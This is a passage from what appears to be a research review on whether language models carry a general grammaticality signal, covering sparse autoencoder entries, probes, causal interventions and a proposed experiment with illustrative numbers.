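An entry for errors seems more likely than an entry for good sentences. Most text is acceptable, so an entry active in every good sentence would incur the sparsity penalty almost all the time, whereas the constants b₂ can represent the normal state without adding to that penalty. Solinsky and Pakhomov found this kind of asymmetry for grammatical number in the three models they studied, which had clear entries for plural nouns but almost none for singular ones, as if singular were the default.

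A dictionary might also lack an entry for errors because errors are rare. If few sentences in the training text are faulty, a dedicated entry would hardly improve the average reconstruction. Failing to find such an entry would be more convincing if the dictionary were trained on a mixture of edited and error-filled text.

### Entries for grammatical concepts and for errors

Dictionaries contain abstract grammatical entries. Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using mostly English text. They fitted probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages, and identified the 32 entries that most influenced each probe's output.

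Different languages' lists for the same concept overlapped by up to 50%. One entry was on the lists of all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every entry shared by two or more languages reduced the Llama probes' performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of these reduced it to 64%. A few entries shared by many languages therefore provided most of the information the probes used.

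Single units appear to be less widely shared across languages. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, Gemma's agreement units for English overlapped by an average of 10% with those for Russian and 2% with those for Chinese. The models and measures differ, but we would expect this contrast if languages share directions more than units.

However, a model needs more than an entry for plural nouns to register an agreement error. In "The cats annoys Tim", the plural noun and the singular verb are each normal on their own, so the model must also represent that they don't match. Shared entries for one concept also don't imply a common entry for all concepts. Lists for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average, and the overlap was highest where one word expresses both concepts, as the French "il" expresses masculine and singular.

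*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) reports a search for entries that respond to errors. Hardy and Padó used existing dictionaries at four depths in each of six models, from GPT-2 small to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. For each of 13 violation types in BLiMP, they scored every entry by its average activation in the bad sentences minus its average in the good ones. No entry was consistently among the top candidates for all 13 types.

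They also switched off the highest-ranked entries. This usually made the ungrammatical sentences more probable, but in most cases it also changed the probability of the grammatical ones. They suggest that many of these entries represent general fluency.

That would be evidence against a detector that responds only to broken rules, but not necessarily against an acceptability signal. Many of BLiMP's grammatical sentences are strange ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), and an acceptability signal should respond somewhat to them. Comparing the entries' activations with human ratings would show whether "general fluency" is close to what people mean by acceptability.

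The failure to find a shared entry is only moderate evidence against a general signal. The ranking used average differences, which favored entries with large activations. It also considered only entries that are more active in bad sentences, so it would have missed one that is normally active and becomes inactive after an error. Hardy and Padó mention that the relevant information may extend over several layers or be hidden inside other entries. Still, their search is the most direct so far, and no one seems to have reported an entry that responds to ungrammatical text in general.

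### Why a dictionary can mislead

A dictionary may have several entries for a concept that the model treats as one. Before the first layer of Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight entries for plural nouns that affected the choice of verb. One was most active for people ("women", "children"), another for objects ("lamps", "trucks") and a third for art and religion ("poets", "saints"). Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each had one dominant plural entry and a few lesser ones.

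If acceptability split in the same way, one entry might respond to agreement errors and another to misplaced "ever", so the model would appear to have separate detectors even though it had a general signal. Comparing the entries' directions would help, because parts of a common signal should point partly the same way, while unrelated detectors should be roughly at right angles. But several overlapping detectors would also point partly the same way, and they can also explain transfer between violation types.

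Dictionaries also vary between training runs. When Paulo and Belrose trained a second autoencoder on Llama-3-8B from a different random start, only 30% of entries recurred (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). Delisle and Tan also found that the entries that look most important can be the least reliable. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random entries.

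This happens because some hidden states contain a few enormous numbers, so nearly all the variation lies along one line. For example, a single entry with the direction (1, 0) can rebuild the hidden state (100, 0), but so can a pair with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 62.5, because their second coordinates cancel. An autoencoder that only limits the number of active entries does not favor either solution, so different runs find different ones. If a researcher removes one entry of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (50, 37.5) or (50, −37.5). The model's predictions then get much worse, which makes the entry look important although it has no meaning of its own.

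The sparsity penalty reduces the problem because it favors the single entry, with an activation of 100, over the pair, with a total of 125. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant line before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 entries then recurred across runs, but only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary did, so anyone who finds an acceptability entry should check for it in a second run.

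Large values can also hide poor reconstruction. The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant line. An acceptability signal could be in that missing 33%, where a search of the dictionaries would not find it.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, studied autoencoders in a setting where the rules of grammar are known exactly. They trained small models on artificial languages, including arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English, until more than 99% of the models' output was well-formed. The quality of the autoencoders depended heavily on technical choices. For example, the researchers replaced the arithmetic model's hidden states with reconstructions from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of activations. The model still produced valid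 expressions 99.9% of the time when the autoencoders used no rescaling, but never when they rescaled both the inputs and the reconstructions.

One entry in the arithmetic model was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. A model has to track this to keep its output well-formed, so the entry looked like part of its grammar. But when Menon and colleagues forced the activation to be high, low or zero, the model still produced the same number of expressions. In the English model, changing an entry that was active only for adjectives also had essentially no effect.

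## Does the model use the signal when it predicts words?

A model can compute something accurately and never use it, as Menon and colleagues found for one entry in their arithmetic model. The same could be true of a grammaticality direction. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that changed a model's hidden states. Li and Kim subtracted other directions from their probe, but they did not change the model, and they mention causal links only as future work. No one seems to have published an intervention along either study's direction. The closest evidence comes from one test on dictionary entries and from causal studies of particular constructions.

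### Which words could the signal affect?

A signal that appears only once the model has read an error can't have affected the probability the model gave that error. In "The cats annoys Tim", the model computes the probability of "annoys" at "cats", before anything is wrong, and Li and Kim's probes found no signal there. The signal they found at the error and at the full stop therefore can't be why the model gives "annoy" a higher probability than "annoys". That difference must come from something the model computes earlier, such as whether the subject is plural.

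The signal could still affect later words, since one error in a text makes further errors more likely. A second verb is a good place to look for this:

- The guards lock the doors, but the key to the cabinets …
- The guards locks the doors, but the key to the cabinets …

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.15 after the first text, but 0.50 and 0.25 after the second. The odds of the correct verb, "is", over "are" fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If a general signal causes this fall, changing only the signal, and not the text, should reproduce it.

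### Five ways to change a hidden state

Take a model with two-dimensional hidden states, an average hidden state μ of (1, 1), and a grammaticality direction d of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. At "cabinets" in the text with "lock", the hidden state h is (0, 8). Its score, measured from the average, is

(h − μ) · d = (−1) × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 5

In the text with "locks", the hidden state s is (−2, −3), which scores −5.

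The simplest intervention is to add a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd

With α = −10, the new state is (−6, 0) and its score is −5. If "are" then becomes more probable, later layers can respond to this direction. But a large α creates hidden states that no real text produces, so later layers may not respond to the direction in ordinary use. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between languages, guards against this by measuring α in units of the average distance between the two languages.

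To test whether the model depends on the direction, researchers remove the component along it:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d = (0, 8) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4)

The score falls from 5 to 0, and everything at right angles to d stays the same. The same operation raises the score of s from −5 to 0. If the model uses the signal, the odds of "is" against "are" should now be about the same in both texts, perhaps 3 to 1. If they remain at 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, something else causes the difference.

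After one direction is removed, a new probe may still be able to read the same property from others. Erasure aims to remove everything a linear probe could use by making the average hidden state the same for good and bad sentences. Logistic regression can then do no better than give every sentence the same probability. Removing the mass-mean direction is enough, because it is the difference between the two averages. Removing a logistic probe's direction usually isn't. In the earlier example with sentences about people, the grammatical sentences were at (3, 2) and (1, −2) and the ungrammatical ones at (−1, 2) and (−3, −2). Removing the mass-mean direction puts both classes at the same two points, (0, 2) and (0, −2). If we instead remove the logistic probe's direction, (2, −1), a new probe can still classify three of the four sentences correctly.

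Erasure could also help show whether a model has one signal or several overlapping ones. A researcher could erase grammaticality separately for each of BLiMP's 12 violation types, which would mean removing at most 12 directions. If removing only the average of those directions changed the model's predictions nearly as much, the model would be relying mostly on what the types have in common.

Researchers can also swap hidden states between the two members of a minimal pair, replacing h with s. Both states come from real text, so neither is unnatural in itself. But s contains everything that the change from "lock" to "locks" affected, including that the last verb was singular. A successful swap therefore shows that the hidden state at that position matters, but doesn't show which part of it matters.

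The fifth method, distributed alignment search, swaps only the part along a direction a:

h′ = h + [(s − h) · a] a

Researchers start with an arbitrary direction a and adjust it step by step, keeping the model's parameters fixed, so that the swap makes the model predict the word that fits s. This search finds whatever direction changes the output, so the evidence has to come from sentences and constructions that were not used to find it.

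With any of these methods, a rise in "are" is not enough to show that the model uses a signal of well-formedness. The reverse sentence, "the keys to the cabinet", distinguishes it from two simpler effects. The probabilities here are again invented:

| | Before | Weaker preference for good grammar | Boost to "are" | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the key to the cabinets": is / are | 0.60 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
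| "the keys to the cabinet": is / are | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.20 |

Only the pattern in the second column of numbers would count as the model using the signal to predict words. There, the wrong verb becomes more probable in both sentences, whichever verb that is, and the combined probability of the two verbs stays the same.

### The closest test so far

Hardy and Padó switched off the dictionary entries that were most active in ungrammatical sentences and set three conditions for calling them violation detectors. Ungrammatical sentences should become more probable, grammatical ones should hardly change, and the effect should be larger for the ungrammatical ones. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen entries.

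Between 6 and 13 of the 13 violation types met the first condition, depending on the model. Only one type, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance. Here are some of the GPT-2 results, with 15 entries switched off:

| Violation type | Change in log probability, ungrammatical sentences | Change in log probability, grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 |
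| Determiner and noun | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Filler-gap constructions | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 |
| Questions formed from places that don't allow them | −0.80 | −0.73 |

Random entries changed these averages by at most 0.07 in either direction.

The agreement result supports the authors' suggestion that the entries represent general fluency, since both kinds of sentence gained about equally. The other results look more specific than the low pass rate implies, because the formula for the third condition compares the two sentences' probabilities after the intervention, not how much each one changed. Determiner errors fail this condition because the grammatical sentences are still more probable, although the ungrammatical ones gained four times as much. If we compare the changes instead, the intervention favoured ungrammatical sentences in 12 of the 13 types, though by less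 than 0.1 in seven of those. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because they come from whichever layer met the most conditions for each type.

Hardy and Padó also scored whole sentences, so their results don't show which words became more probable. A violation signal could raise the probability only of words after the error. If the error word itself became more probable, the entries must have influenced the prediction before there was any violation, and they would be better described as part of the mechanism that picks the right form. Scoring each word would settle this, but it would not establish a general signal, because the researchers chose the entries separately for each violation type.

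Steering has had some success with related properties. In preliminary experiments, Lepori and colleagues added their plausibility directions while models were generating text, and many of the continuations became improbable or impossible as intended. They measured this by the surprisal that the unaltered model assigned to the first five new tokens, which would also rise if steering produced garbled text. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of acceptability, in which people accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", though both are grammatical. In six models, they shifted hidden states along directions for factors such as how common a property is, and the models' ratings moved as predicted. They measured stated judgements, so their result doesn't show what models use in ordinary word prediction.

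### Causal results for agreement and filler-gap sentences

There is much better evidence that models use the signal for particular constructions. A sentence can end after "I know who the man liked", but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used distributed alignment search to find directions that control whether a model predicts an object, and reported the results in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked", in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 200 sentences and their minimal-pair partners for each search, and tested the smallest model on 400 new sentences from each construction.

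To test whether the constructions share a mechanism, the researchers learned directions from six of them and applied these to the seventh. In one-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on two controls at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had similar continuations to the filler-gap sentences, but the right one depended on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or not ("ran"). This second control rules out the possibility that the directions simply make a full stop more probable.

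The sharing was incomplete. Directions worked less well when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even within one construction. Directions from one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at a verb that introduces a second clause, such as "say", and regained it gradually over the following words. Mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones, and the researchers suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for the common ones and reuse them for similar, rarer ones. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) applied the method to a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by the age of 12. The results suggest that even this model shares a mechanism between questions and sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", though the mechanism varies with the particular words.

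The later multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues shows how agreement information moves through a sentence. With prompts like "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", swaps worked at "man" or "men" in the early layers, at the words in between in the middle layers, and at the last word before the verb in the late layers. The directions also affected grammatical continuations not used in the search, but had significantly less effect on unrelated pairs of words such as "dog" and "run". They therefore seem to carry number in general, not just a preference for "is" or "are".

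Related constructions thus share mechanisms, but these experiments show hardly any sharing between agreement and filler-gap sentences. A model with several such mechanisms could get most minimal pairs right without a general acceptability signal. But the weak transfer isn't evidence against a general signal, because these directions help the model choose the correct form and don't register errors.

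The experiments by Kryvosheieva and colleagues have the same gap, because when they switched off the units for each BLiMP set, they tested the model only on other sentences from that set. Switching off the agreement units and testing the model on sentences with a misplaced "ever" would show whether the model also gets worse at detecting a different type of violation.

### Why a good probe direction can be a poor lever

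Suppose an error changes two numbers in the hidden state, with x falling from 4 to −4 and y from 1 to −1. Later layers don't use x, and the model's log odds for the correct verb are 2y. If both numbers are equally noisy, a search for the single number that best indicates an error will select x. It will detect errors very well, but setting it to zero won't change the model's predictions.

The mass-mean direction includes both numbers, so it does better. But it points mostly along x, so a step of length 1 moves y by only 0.24. A step of the same length along y would have about four times the effect.

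Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. Observing a model on ordinary text shows how its output varies with hidden states that ordinary text produces. In the example, x and y always change together, so no amount of observation could reveal that only y matters. An intervention separates them. For small changes, its average effect is

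effect ≈ average of (Δ · ∇F)

where Δ is the change to the hidden state, F is the output, and the gradient ∇F lists how fast the output changes with each number in the hidden state. Here ∇F is (0, 2). Setting x from 4 to 0 means that Δ is (−4, 0), so the effect is zero. A probe would predict a fall of 2, because across ordinary sentences the output rises by half a point for every point of x.

The researchers tested how well the gradient and the probe predicted the effect of removing dictionary entries in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When a removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe probably scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for entries that were active only on earlier tokens. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability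 of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the entry ranked first by association hardly changed this probability. Removing the entry ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that removal changed the hidden state only a quarter as much.

This suggests a first check on the grammaticality probes that takes little compute. A researcher could compute the gradient of the odds of "is" against "are" and measure how much of it lies along the probe's direction. If the share is close to zero in every layer, small changes along that direction will have little effect on the odds.

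The effect of a signal can also depend on context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same entries from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and rarely found a consistent change in the scores of possible next words. The effects varied especially widely for entries associated with operations such as copying. The effects of a signal for well-formedness should also vary with context, because weakening it would favour "are" after "the key" and "is" after "the keys". Its average effect on either word could be close to zero even if it affected the prediction in every sentence.

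Zhou and colleagues found a clear case of a model encoding information it does not use. The model's vectors for verbs contained both a verb's preference for a particular sentence structure and an error signal that could, in theory, drive learning from context. Editing the preference changed which structures the model favoured, but the model did not use the error signal when producing text.

A good probe is still a reason to try an intervention. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that when two sets of hidden states are better separated, using a direction between them to steer the model tends to work better, even after adjusting for other major factors.

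### Random directions, damaged text and backup routes

Any large enough change to a hidden state alters the output, so researchers compare changes along the chosen direction with equally large changes along random ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for a direction that reflects whether answers are correct. In Qwen2-7B, steering along that direction shifted the results by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the chosen direction.

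When the intervention removes a direction, a control of equal size has to change the hidden state by the same amount. Removing a random direction changes very little, because it typically accounts for only about 1/64 of the length of a hidden state with 4,096 numbers. A fairer control adds a random vector as long as the change that the real removal makes. Even this may be too easy to beat, because real text barely moves the hidden state in most random directions. A direction fitted to shuffled labels and scaled to the same length would be a harder test, since it comes from real hidden states.

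Real sentences can also supply controls. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests agreement with 32,000 prompts in which a subject and a distracting noun can each be singular or plural. Swapping in material from a prompt whose subject differs in number should change the verb, but doing the same with a prompt whose distractor differs should not, even though the text changes just as much. The experiment also uses separate templates and words for choosing the entries and for testing them.

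A strong enough push in almost any direction will damage fluency and produce grammatical errors, so an increase in errors doesn't show that the researcher has found the grammaticality signal. The damage can also appear suddenly as the strength increases. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed one entry in Qwen3-1.7B at a strength of 500, 89.6% of completions remained intact, meaning that they had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequences. At 1,000, only 29.2% did. A second automatic check flagged just 10.4% of completions at the higher strength, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed most of the damage. Testing several moderate strengths, and measuring unrelated predictions such as factual recall alongside the verbs, would make a specific effect easier to recognise.

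A model may also compensate for what researchers remove. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted dictionary entries that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. But with one family of dictionaries, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among possible next words in 96% to 98% of cases. Entries from the other families were harder to replace, so how redundant an entry appears depends partly on the dictionary.

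A null result for grammaticality could have a similar cause. If a researcher erases the signal at "cabinets" in layer 10, later layers can still recompute it from the hidden states at "guards" and "locks". To prevent this, the researcher has to erase the signal at every position from the error onwards and in every later layer, and should fit a new probe to confirm that the information has not returned. If the odds of "is" against "are" still differed between the two texts after that, the difference would have to come from something other than a linearly readable grammaticality signal.

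## What experiment would separate the competing explanations?

The context effect and the hidden-state signal come from separate experiments. Sinha and colleagues varied the text before a sentence but measured only output probabilities, while Li and Kim read hidden states but used isolated sentences. The combined experiment proposed here could show whether the signal that probes detect also causes the drop in accuracy after mismatched errors. No one seems to have run it, but researchers have already carried out parts of it for other properties, especially truth.

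### The proposed design

A researcher could divide BLiMP's 12 violation types into three groups with different roles. Types that may share words or mechanisms should stay together:

| Role | Violation types |
|---|---|
| Fitting the direction | agreement of verbs, determiners and reflexives; placement of reflexives |
| Test pairs | filler-gap constructions; questions formed from places that don't allow them; verbs with the wrong kind of subject or object; misuse of words like "likely" and "eager" before another verb |
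| Prefixes | misplaced "ever" and "any"; quantifiers; ellipsis; irregular forms |

The researcher would then:

1. fit a mass-mean direction at each layer, using good and bad sentences with the same lengths and average log probabilities;
2. fit a second direction that predicts log probability, using good sentences only;
3. put the test pairs after long prefixes of bad sentences, after the good versions of the same sentences, and after matched prefixes;
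4. record the score along both directions throughout the prefix and the test sentence;
5. remove each direction in turn and measure accuracy again;
6. lower the score artificially without any prefix, and check whether accuracy falls as it does after bad text.

Swapping the groups' roles gives six versions of the experiment, which would show whether the result depends on a particular choice of violation types.

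The good sentence in a minimal pair is usually more probable, so to balance probability the researcher has to match bad sentences containing common words with good sentences containing rarer ones. The direction may then partly encode word rarity. This should not distort the comparison between good and bad prefixes, because they contain nearly the same words.

Li and Kim's directions would not work here because they come from the last layer. When a model processes a new token, it uses earlier layers' results for the previous tokens, but not the last layer's output.

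The proposed intervention should include the lower and middle layers, based on the results in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026). In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. Ding found that this abandoned reading makes models more likely to treat a noun in a later sentence as an object. Replacing the hidden states at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted" removed almost all of this effect in two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, replacing the states only in the upper half of the network left the effect unchanged.

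### Tracking the score through the context

The score at the end of a faulty sentence should be low because that sentence is faulty. To test whether errors also lower the scores of later sentences, a researcher could place the same neutral sentence, such as "The train was late", after one, three or ten faulty sentences, and then after the corrected versions of those sentences. If the neutral sentence scores lower after the faulty versions, the model is carrying information about earlier errors forward.

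Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a direction for factuality in this way. They fitted it on correct and incorrect answers to yes/no questions, then measured the gap between the two kinds of answer as a conversation progressed. For a test pair, the equivalent is

gap = score(good sentence) − score(bad sentence)

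The gap would be especially informative after matched errors, which make the models assign the bad sentence a higher probability than the good one. The gap should then be negative for a direction that tracks likelihood but still positive for one that tracks grammaticality, because "The cats annoys Tim" remains ungrammatical no matter how many similar errors come before it.

Lampinen and colleagues' results make this test harder to interpret. When they told a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, the factuality gap became negative. They then fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples included, but after some conversations it still reversed on related questions. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, for example, it reversed on questions about consciousness but stayed roughly stable on basic science. A negative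 gap for agreement errors could therefore mean that the direction tracks likelihood, or that the model now treats those errors as correct in this text. Testing other violation types after the same prefix would show how far the reversal extends, but it would not fully separate these two possibilities.

The factuality gap changed little in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A null result in GPT-2 or a small OPT model would therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

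### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "the direction" is the one fitted with probability balanced, and the prefixes are mismatched unless stated otherwise.

| Explanation | Transfer to the test pairs | Neutral sentence after bad prefixes | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General acceptability feature | succeeds | score falls | reverses most of the mismatched drop and a smaller part of the matched drop |
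| Separate detectors | fails | score stays the same | changes neither drop |
| Readout of likelihood | fails, but the direction for log probability still works on ordinary pairs | only the score for log probability falls | changes neither drop, but removing the direction for log probability may reverse the mismatched one |
| Copying from the context | no prediction | score stays the same | changes neither drop |

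Because copying and a general feature can coexist, the most informative result would be a difference between the matched and mismatched drops.

A test for copying could follow the method Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models example classifications with wrong labels, which made the models mislabel new items. In GPT-J, they identified five attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and repeat them. Disabling these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct labels and prompts with incorrect labels by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets. It had a negligible effect when the labels were correct.

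A researcher could look for attention heads that do the same with matched grammatical errors. If disabling those heads reverses only the matched drop, and removing the direction reverses only the mismatched drop, then the two drops have different causes.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that carry over an operation from earlier examples, such as adding one to every answer, rather than copying particular words. It warns that disabling such heads could harm useful abilities, because they also help with tasks like decoding a cipher.

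### Expected numbers

We can estimate the results for a general feature by assuming that the effects of the context and of the intervention add up in log odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern when they gave models examples of a personality and also steered them towards it. Their formula is

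log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ, α and a are fitted to the model's behaviour. On data left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Suppose that a model passes 80% of test pairs without a prefix, 60% after mismatched errors and 15% after matched ones. These drops of 20 and 65 points are at the top of the published mismatched range and in the middle of the matched one. Suppose also that the model's preferences for the good sentence, in log odds, follow a bell curve with the same spread in all three conditions. If the general feature causes the whole mismatched drop and also contributes equally to the matched one, removal should have these effects:

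| Prefix | Average preference, in standard deviations | Accuracy | Average preference after removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 80% | 0.84 | 80% |
| Mismatched errors | 0.25 | 60% | 0.84 | 80% |
| Matched errors | −1.04 | 15% | −0.45 | 33% |

Removing the direction adds 0.59 standard deviations after either kind of error. This reverses the whole drop in accuracy after mismatched errors, but only 18 of the 65 percentage points lost after matched errors. Copying would have to explain the other 47. The direction will probably capture the feature imperfectly, but if it captured 70% of the effect, accuracy after mismatched errors would still recover to 75%.

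The drop in accuracy when the prefix errors differ in type from the test pair may be well below 20 points, because Sinha and colleagues' mismatched prefixes could include errors of the same type. A smaller drop would still be measurable, since an accuracy of 80% on 4,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Recording the change in log probability for each pair would make the test more sensitive, because accuracy changes only when the model's preference reverses.

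The formula also gives a prediction for step 6. If the log odds of the bad sentence start at −2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the model needs four matched errors to reach even odds, since −2 + √4 = 0. It needs nine if raising the grammaticality score subtracts 1 from the log odds, and one if lowering the score adds 1.

As a further check, a researcher could make intermediate changes to the score, such as setting its value after ten faulty sentences to its usual value after one. If the model uses the signal, accuracy should rise to about its level after one faulty sentence. Zhou and colleagues graded their edits of verb preferences in this way, and reversing the preferences also reversed their effect on the strength of priming.

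### Controls

Varying the prefix can separate sensitivity to grammar, to acceptability more broadly, and to low probability under the model. Researchers should choose improbable but acceptable prefixes with the same average log probability as the faulty ones.

| Prefix | If the model tracks grammaticality | If it tracks acceptability | If it tracks surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty ("The boys knows Sue") | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
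| Acceptable but improbable, with rare names | no change | little change | accuracy falls |
| Grammatical but implausible ("The pencil admires the clouds") | no change | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Nonsense words ("The wugs daxes the blick") | lower than after the corrected version | lower than after the corrected version | falls about equally after both versions |

The score along the direction should follow the same pattern as accuracy. The implausible prefixes matter most for the wording of the 2023 conjecture.

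The intervention also needs the usual comparison with random changes of equal size. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), switching off selected hidden states lowered BLiMP accuracy, but switching off random ones lowered it almost as much.

General damage to the model would be easy to mistake for success after matched errors. Damage tends to push accuracy towards 50%, so it could produce a rise from 15% to 33%. It couldn't explain a rise from 60% to 80%, so the mismatched condition is the better test.

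An intervention might also restore accuracy by stopping the model from using its context at all. To check this, the researcher could remove the direction after acceptable matched prefixes, which normally raise accuracy by at least 15 points. If the model is still using its context, most of that gain should remain, and the model should still be able to repeat a name from the prefix.

Finally, the intervention should leave ordinary prediction intact. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures side effects as the share of unrelated questions that a model answered correctly before an intervention but not after it. For the most effective method on Llama-3.1-8B, this share was 21%, which would be too much damage for the grammar experiment. The researcher could use both this measure and the change in log probability on ordinary Wikipedia text.

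### Results that would count against the conjecture

A failed removal would be hard to interpret on its own. Ding's probes identified whether a noun was a subject or an object with 96% to 99% accuracy in seven models. But moving hidden states along the probe's direction reduced the priming effect more than moving them along random directions in only three of those models. Replacing the whole hidden state worked better in six of the seven, so the information seems to span several directions.

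The researcher should therefore also fit a direction on the prefixes' own violation types. If removing this direction restored accuracy but removing the fitting group's direction did not, the violations would be affecting the model through signals specific to their type. This would be strong evidence against a general feature, as long as the fitting group's direction worked well as a probe. If neither removal had an effect, the result would be ambiguous.

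The conjecture would also lose its main behavioural support if the mismatched drop disappeared once the prefixes and test pairs shared no violation type, or if acceptable but improbable prefixes caused an equally large drop. Neither result would rule out a grammaticality signal for single sentences, which the probing studies support independently.

Some positive results would be ambiguous too. If the neutral sentence's score fell but removing the direction changed nothing, the model might be representing earlier errors without using them. If removing the direction reversed only part of the drop in the mismatched case, the direction might be capturing a general feature poorly, or there might be several overlapping detectors.

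### Do faulty sentences occur together in training text?

A general acceptability feature would help prediction most if different types of error tend to occur in the same documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar explanation for truth directions. It suggests that true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so a model predicts better if it identifies which kind of text it is processing.

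They tested this idea by training small models on pairs of simple facts. In each pair, either both facts were correct or both had random answers. If a share ρ of the pairs is correct and there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is saves a model

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

on the second answer. This is 1 bit when half the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer model developed a direction that separated true from false. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the direction appeared after about 7,500. A rare kind of text can therefore be enough to produce such a signal.

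Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the closest existing parallel to the proposed experiment. They gave Llama-3-8B statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, its probability for the correct answer to a third was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the hidden states in layer 11 tended to raise this probability. But all the statements were of the same kind, so the experiment resembles the matched condition and copying could explain the drop. The rise also doesn't show that the false statements acted through the truth direction, since adding that direction might raise the probability regardless of what had lowered it.

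Their evidence about real text is limited. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. But the annotators were labeling whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse counts as "false". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether false statements cluster.

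Li and Kim note that no one knows whether ungrammatical sentences cluster, and that researchers could check in the public training data of Pythia and OLMo. In the earlier invented example, where 5% of texts are careless, two sentences from the same text would both be faulty nearly eight times as often as chance predicts. For the conjecture, the more important figure is the clustering of different violation types:

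clustering = P(agreement error and misplaced "ever" in the same text) / [P(agreement error) × P(misplaced "ever")]

with the probabilities calculated for texts of similar length. A value well above 1 would give a model a reason to learn a general signal. If only errors of the same type clustered, separate error rates would be enough.

Automatic grammar checkers could distort the measurement, because any false alarms they raise on dialect or technical language will also cluster. Hand-corrected text would avoid this problem, but suitable collections are scarce. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) provides English web text corrected by two experts, but its sentences are shuffled for copyright reasons, so it doesn't show which ones occurred together. *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) keeps documents intact and has 83,058 sentences.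 Its informal web texts average fewer than two sentences each, so a pilot study would need longer texts, such as the formal ones by native speakers, which average more than 20.

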